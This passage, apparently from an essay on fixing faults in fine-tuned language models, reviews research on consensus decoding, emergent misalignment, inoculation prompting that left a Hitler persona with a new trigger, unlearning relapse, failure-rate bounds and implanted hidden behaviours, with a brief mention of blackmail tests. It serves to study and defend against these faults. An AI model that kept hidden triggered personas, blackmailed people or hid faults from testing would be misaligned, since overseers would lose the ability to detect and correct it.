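s(v) = minᵢ πᵢ(v)

where πᵢ(v) is the probability of token v under model i. Dividing by the sum of these scores gives probabilities again. A second version starts from the base model. If every fine-tuned model raised a token's probability, or every one lowered it, the method applies the smallest of those changes. Otherwise, the token keeps its original probability. The results then go through the same rescaling.

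Consider a question about favourite animals, with three possible answers. Model A has acquired a love of pandas, and model B answers as the base model did:

| Next token | Model A | Model B and base | Average of A and B | Lowest | Relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| panda | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| dog | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| cat | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.4 |

Averaging keeps half of A's preference. Taking the lowest probability removes most of it, but rescaling then raises "panda" slightly above its original 0.1. The second version removes the preference completely because B didn't share the change.

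Consensus decoding leaves every model's weights unchanged, so Model A still states a preference for pandas when run alone. It also requires running every model to produce each token. Narang and colleagues' main method therefore trains a fresh copy of the base model on the joint answers. The resulting model takes the same compute to run as any one of the originals.

Both approaches were tested with two versions of Qwen3-8B that had learned to end answers with a joke. Through subliminal learning from number sequences, one had also acquired a preference for pandas and the other a preference for eagles. With consensus decoding relative to the base model, 88.3% of answers still included the joke, and the two animal preferences were a combined 1.6 percentage points above their original rates. The freshly trained copy included the joke in 86.2% of answers, and its preferences were a combined 0.6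 points above the original rates. In an easier test with visible faults, the two models started their answers with different unwanted words, and neither consensus decoding nor the copy trained on it produced either word in 320 answers.

The decoding can also work without access to a model's weights if the service provides the probabilities of likely next tokens. Narang and colleagues used system prompts to give copies of Kimi K2.6 different animal preferences. The preferred animals appeared 34 to 41 percentage points more often than normal in the separate copies' answers, but only 1.5 points more often in the joint answers.

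A more practical experiment trained four models to identify what a user wanted, such as setting an alarm. Up to three of them also learned to give harmful medical advice. The final copy, trained on their joint answers, identified the user's intent 86% to 88% of the time, compared with 66% for the base model. It gave bad medical advice in only two to four of 80 answers (2.5% to 5%), even when three of the four models had learned to do so. The models with harmful training all used the same data and differed only in their random starting conditions, so the experiment did not test independent suppliers.

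Requiring every model to agree can remove useful behaviour too. When one of four models had not learned to tell jokes, this strict rule eliminated the jokes. Requiring only three to agree brought them back in 104 of 128 answers. But in the medical experiment, the same relaxed rule produced bad advice in 1, 13 and 36 of 80 answers when one, two and three of the models had learned it, respectively. The strict rule also treats different wording as disagreement, for example when one model introduces its joke with "Joke:" and another with "Humor:", so Narang and colleagues had to add a step that compares short continuations by meaning.

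This method requires a set of comparison models and a rule for how many must agree, but the developer doesn't have to specify a good or bad output. It assumes that more of the models share the useful behaviour than share any one fault. Models that had all trained with OpenAI's Nerdy reward would probably all have favoured goblins, and a consensus between them would have kept that preference. One supplier posing as several could also create a false consensus.

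STIFLE treats whatever is constant across datasets as the unwanted trait, because its datasets come from one teacher and cover different tasks. Consensus decoding treats it as the skill to keep, because the method is meant for datasets that come from different sources and cover the same task. A developer who confuses the two situations could accidentally remove the skill with STIFLE or preserve the fault with consensus decoding.

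## Testing a repair whose cause is unknown

A developer who can name the cause of a behaviour can test a repair on the cause itself. To check a new version of the reward behind the goblin habit, for example, OpenAI could use it to score pairs of answers, one with creature words and one without, and see whether the answers with creatures still scored higher. That check doesn't require knowing which conversations bring out goblins. When nobody can name the cause, a developer can check only the effects people have already noticed, and has to guess from them how the model will behave elsewhere.

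When a behaviour stops appearing in tests, the repair may have removed it, so that no realistic input brings it out, or only suppressed it on the inputs that were tested. Dubiński and colleagues tried an ordinary repair on GPT-4o models that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, training them further on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Misaligned answers to the eight standard questions almost disappeared. When a system prompt asked for answers in the form of code, the rate was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%. The extra training had helped, but a developer who used only the standard questions would have thought the fault was gone.

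### What to test, and in what order

Testing should start with new prompts for the same behaviour. The prompts a developer used to find the fault or tune the repair are a poor test, since the developer will have kept whichever version did best on them. The new prompts should vary in wording, format and language, and some should resemble the text used in the repair.

A repair can seem to remove a fault while giving it a new trigger, as Dubiński and colleagues found when they tested inoculation prompting. A developer using this method adds an instruction that accounts for the bad behaviour to the bad training examples, hoping the model won't behave that way without the instruction. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. When a question asked for that format, models fine-tuned without an added instruction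 gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. Ten other models were trained on the same data with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without a system prompt, seven of the ten gave the name at most 1% of the time. But the rate rose to nearly 100% when the researchers restored the training prompt, and even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back.

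The next step is to test the repaired model on unrelated prompts, because both faults and repairs can affect behaviour that nobody thought to check. A few safety benchmarks are not enough. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment tests. The average correlation between two tests was only 0.107, so a model's rank on one was a poor guide to its rank on another. They also used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as honesty and caution. The resulting model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 tests unlike its training data, but significantly worse on three. A developer also has to allow for chance, since at the usual 5% threshold a repair that changed nothing would still appear to change two or three of the 53 results.

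The developer should then test general ability, because a model can lose a fault by getting worse at everything. One of Rosser and Lee's retrained models stopped citing ethical frameworks apparently because it had never properly become an assistant. A model can also lose something more specific, such as helpfulness, which a test of safety alone would not detect. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four open models on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Across all the training procedures, safer models were less helpful, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation. Even models trained for both qualities at once followed this pattern, although the training data included examples that scored well on both.

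A developer can test whether the choice of target mattered by repeating the edit on a random direction or on random training examples, as several of the deletion studies did. The control should resemble the real edit as closely as possible. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to cure emergent misalignment almost immediately. The researchers then evened out a surface feature of the training data while keeping its meaning, and the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper concludes that such results may partly reflect superficial properties of the data, which a control that differed from the real examples in both content and style would not have revealed.

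### Relapse after further training

The last test is to train the repaired model on ordinary data and see whether the fault returns. This matters because developers keep updating their models and customers fine-tune them. The best measurements come from research on unlearning, where the goal is to make a model forget particular facts.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, started with a Llama 2 model that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They used three unlearning methods to make it forget ten of the authors, continuing until it no longer produced their names. They then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless datasets. The first contained the forgotten authors' names in other questions about them, such as where they were born. The second contained questions asking for the full names of different authors. The researchers counted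 a relapse only if the model gave a forgotten author's exact full name when asked.

The questions about different authors caused more relapse with all three methods. In one comparison, the model had gone through 50 steps of gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted answers less likely. A few steps of training on the different authors then brought back names, while many steps on the forgotten authors' other details brought back none. With another method, SCRUB, the names came back completely. The questions about different authors didn't contain those names, so the model must have kept them.

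Yoon and colleagues found that the important factor was similar sentence structure rather than a shared topic. This helps a developer who has no label for a fault and may not know what it is about, but can see the format of the prompts that trigger it. The relapse test should include harmless training data in that format and measure the fault repeatedly during training. When Yoon and colleagues re-examined an earlier benchmark, they found that recovery rose and fell as training continued, so a single measurement at the end could miss it.

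Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Erase or Hide?*. They estimated how much each neuron (here, a single number in a model's activations) raised or lowered the probability of an answer the model had been trained to forget. Common unlearning methods mostly strengthened the neurons that lowered this probability and did less to weaken those that raised it. Later training could then disrupt the suppression and bring the answer back.

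The relapse figures are weaker evidence than they look. The test used three-option questions, and accuracy on the forgotten facts started at 0%. After fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary instructions, a Llama model scored between 13% and 33%, depending on the unlearning method. Random guessing would score 33%, so the model may simply have stopped avoiding the right answer. Only one result, 64% for a Qwen model after gradient ascent, was clearly better than guessing.

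A test for relapse also needs a baseline. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studies models of knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts, and compares each repaired model with one retrained without the deleted facts. The retrained model also recovered some of those facts after further training, so recovery alone doesn't prove that a repair failed. A developer who doesn't know which data caused a fault can't retrain a model without that data. The closest substitute is probably a version of the model from before the fault appeared, given the same further training as the repaired model.

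Repairs to a model's internals can fail in a similar way. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used steering to find autoencoder features that controlled emergent misalignment, then penalised the model for strengthening those features during fine-tuning. This reduced misalignment by 93% on average across six kinds of training data. When they fine-tuned for much longer, misalignment returned, apparently through other features or layers.

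Plaut's experiment had a more encouraging result. It trained models for safety and then for helpfulness, using half of the ToolEmu tasks for training and half for testing. The measure of persistence was

(S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

where S_both is the safety score after both stages, S_safe the score after safety training alone, and S_help the score after helpfulness training alone. If these were 1.84, 2 and 1, for example, persistence would be 84%, which is the figure Plaut reports. However, the second stage penalised the model for moving far from its safety-trained version, which probably helped to preserve the gains. Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that their model became less misaligned than a comparison model after training on harmful medical answers, but they say more work is needed to isolate the reason.

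Relapse is common but not inevitable. If a fault returns under harmless training, the repair probably only suppressed it. Even if it doesn't return, training that nobody tried may still bring it back.

### What no failures in 300 trials means

Suppose a developer samples 300 independent conversations after a repair and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

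p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If the repaired model shows no failures in about 300 trials, the developer can put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on its failure rate. If the rate were higher than that, a test with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. For large samples without failures, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

For a behaviour that appears once in 100,000 conversations, a bound of 1% is of little use. The table gives the bound after a test with no failures, and the chance that a test of that size would catch such a behaviour at least once:

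| Conversations | Upper bound if none fail | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 26% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 95% |

If a model fails in one of every 100,000 conversations, it would pass a 300-conversation test 99.7% of the time without any repair. If the developer thought beforehand that a repair had a 50% chance of having worked completely, passing the test should raise that estimate to less than 50.1%. If the repair did nothing, a service with a million conversations a day would still produce about ten failures daily.

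Larger samples help, but somebody has to grade them. In a sample of 300,000 conversations, a grader that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones would raise about 300 false alarms and catch about three real failures.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, and many answers to a few prompts are not. The standard test for emergent misalignment often takes 100 answers to each of eight questions. If all 800 answers were independent and none showed the fault, the bound on the fault rate would be 0.37%. But if the fault depends mainly on the prompt, the test has effectively sampled only eight prompts, and the bound on the share of prompts that trigger the fault is 31%. That bound also assumes that the eight prompts are a random sample of those users send.

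A sample of any size cannot measure how a model behaves on inputs outside the distribution it came from. If a fault appears only when a prompt asks for code, a million conversations without code will not reveal it. Even a test that includes the right prompts may miss a rare fault. At the 0.41% rate that Dubiński and colleagues found with their coding prompt, a test of 300 answers would show no failures 29% of the time.

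Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast failures in up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. They estimated the probability that each tested prompt would produce the unwanted behaviour, even when that probability was tiny, instead of just recording whether it happened. They could then extrapolate because the highest probability in a sample grows predictably with the number of prompts. The method requires a description of the bad output but not of its cause. It can't forecast failures on kinds of prompt that the sample leaves out.

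A behaviour that is rare overall may be common on the few prompts that trigger it. If one prompt in 50,000 produces a fault half the time, the overall rate is 1 in 100,000. A developer who has kept such a prompt from a user's complaint can run it 300 times on the original model and expect about 150 failures. No failures in 300 runs of the repaired model would be strong evidence that the repair worked for that prompt, though other prompts might still trigger the fault. The developer can also amplify the suspected direction in the weights to make a rare effect common enough to measure.

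### Do results on implanted faults carry over?

Researchers have used models with implanted behaviours to score most methods for finding and removing unlabelled causes, because scoring requires knowing the right answer. AuditBench suggested that success depends on how a model learned its fault, but some of its models may have shown their behaviours more strongly than others, which could also explain the result.

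Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for that. They gave small models three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military conversations. They taught each habit in seven ways, using example conversations, invented documents or preference pairs, with and without unrelated data. In the most realistic version, they built the habit into the preference training that had helped turn OLMo 2 into an assistant. They adjusted the training so that nearly all versions showed a given habit about equally often.

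The versions still differed greatly in how easily tools could identify the habit, and no training method was the easiest or hardest for every habit. The realistic version was usually among the hardest. Using activation oracles, an investigator found the right habit on average 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, 16.3% in models that had learned the habit from another model's answers, and 10.8% in the realistic versions. Mixing in unrelated data, which researchers often do to make an implanted fault more realistic, had no consistent effect.

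These results suggest that tests on implanted faults often make tools look better than they are. But the models had only about 1 billion parameters, and a preference for Italian food may be represented differently from a tendency to deceive.

Clumsy training can make a fault unrealistically hard to find as well as unrealistically easy. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 models that an earlier project had trained to follow a hidden rule, for example about whether to buy a car. That training had lowered the quality of the models' conversation and made their written reasoning easy to tell from the original model's. Retraining the models on preference pairs repaired much of the damage. Where general ability recovered most, the hidden rule also tended to become easier to find with the logit lens, a tool that lists the words an activation would make most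 likely. Because the distortion can go either way, a developer can't just apply a fixed discount to published scores.

Evidence from natural faults is scarcer. Karvonen and colleagues found that three tools with successes on implanted faults did not help a model predict natural behaviour. The result was the same whether the predictor came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and it didn't change after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool. But the task had also changed, from finding a hidden habit to predicting the effect of an edit, so the study doesn't show how much of the failure came from the faults being natural.

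All three studies tested ways of finding or explaining behaviour, not ways of removing it. Repairs may depend even more than these methods on how a fault arose. A behaviour learned in a brief round of fine-tuning may be concentrated in a small weight update that a developer can remove, while one that developed over months of training may have no small update to remove.

### Is an explanation necessary?

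Researchers disagree about whether a developer needs to understand a fault to trust its repair. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that two models can give the same answers for different reasons, one sound and one brittle, and that ordinary tests may not distinguish them. They argue that an explanation of the mechanism could predict where the brittle model will fail, but they count an explanation as evaluation only if it is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

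A translation model that has to choose a gender for "doctor" in Spanish illustrates the difficulty. Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that leads the model to choose the masculine form might represent either "doctor" or "male", and no example like the training data can settle which. An example with a female doctor would help, because the two explanations lead to different predictions about it. The developer can use an explanation to choose which case to test, but still has to run the test.

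Lee and colleagues concede that current methods often do not meet their standard. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours, the same change works on some inputs but not on similar ones, and several features can seem to control the same behaviour.

Kutasov and colleagues accept a measured change in behaviour as enough to show that a repair worked for some narrow problems, such as a particular trick for getting around a model's rules. In those cases, they think it is sensible to train directly on the failing examples. They reject this approach for blackmail, which they consider a symptom of a broader failure. Training against the blackmail test could stop the blackmail without fixing the broader failure, which would then be harder to detect.

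Measurement is enough when a fault is common and does little harm. If a model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers, a sample of 10,000 fresh conversations would contain about 100 such answers before the repair. Finding none in a sample of the same size afterwards would put the rate below 0.03%, and nobody would be hurt if the habit survived in some unusual setting. The effort of explaining the habit would be hard to justify, except to stop the next model from learning it.

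Measurement is less satisfactory when a common fault is dangerous. A developer can show that a model gives bad medical advice much less often than before, but the remaining cases matter, and they may be concentrated among patients or questions that the test left out. Even a partial explanation of the fault could suggest where to look. If it turned out to be wrong, the extra tests would have done little harm, provided they didn't replace the ordinary ones.

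The case for explaining a failure is strongest when it is rare and severe, because ordinary sampling can't rule it out. A correct explanation could identify prompts that trigger the fault before any user sends one, and 300 runs on those prompts would be far more informative than 300 random conversations. But explanations of rare failures are also the hardest to check, because there are few known failures to compare them with. Karvonen and colleagues' results give little reason to rely on current tools to predict which prompts will trigger a fault. Karvonen and colleagues did have some success training models to predict how edits to a prompt would change the models' own behaviour, which suggests that useful predictions might not require an explanation in human terms. A developer could check those predictions on common behaviours, but would not know whether they held for the rare failure.
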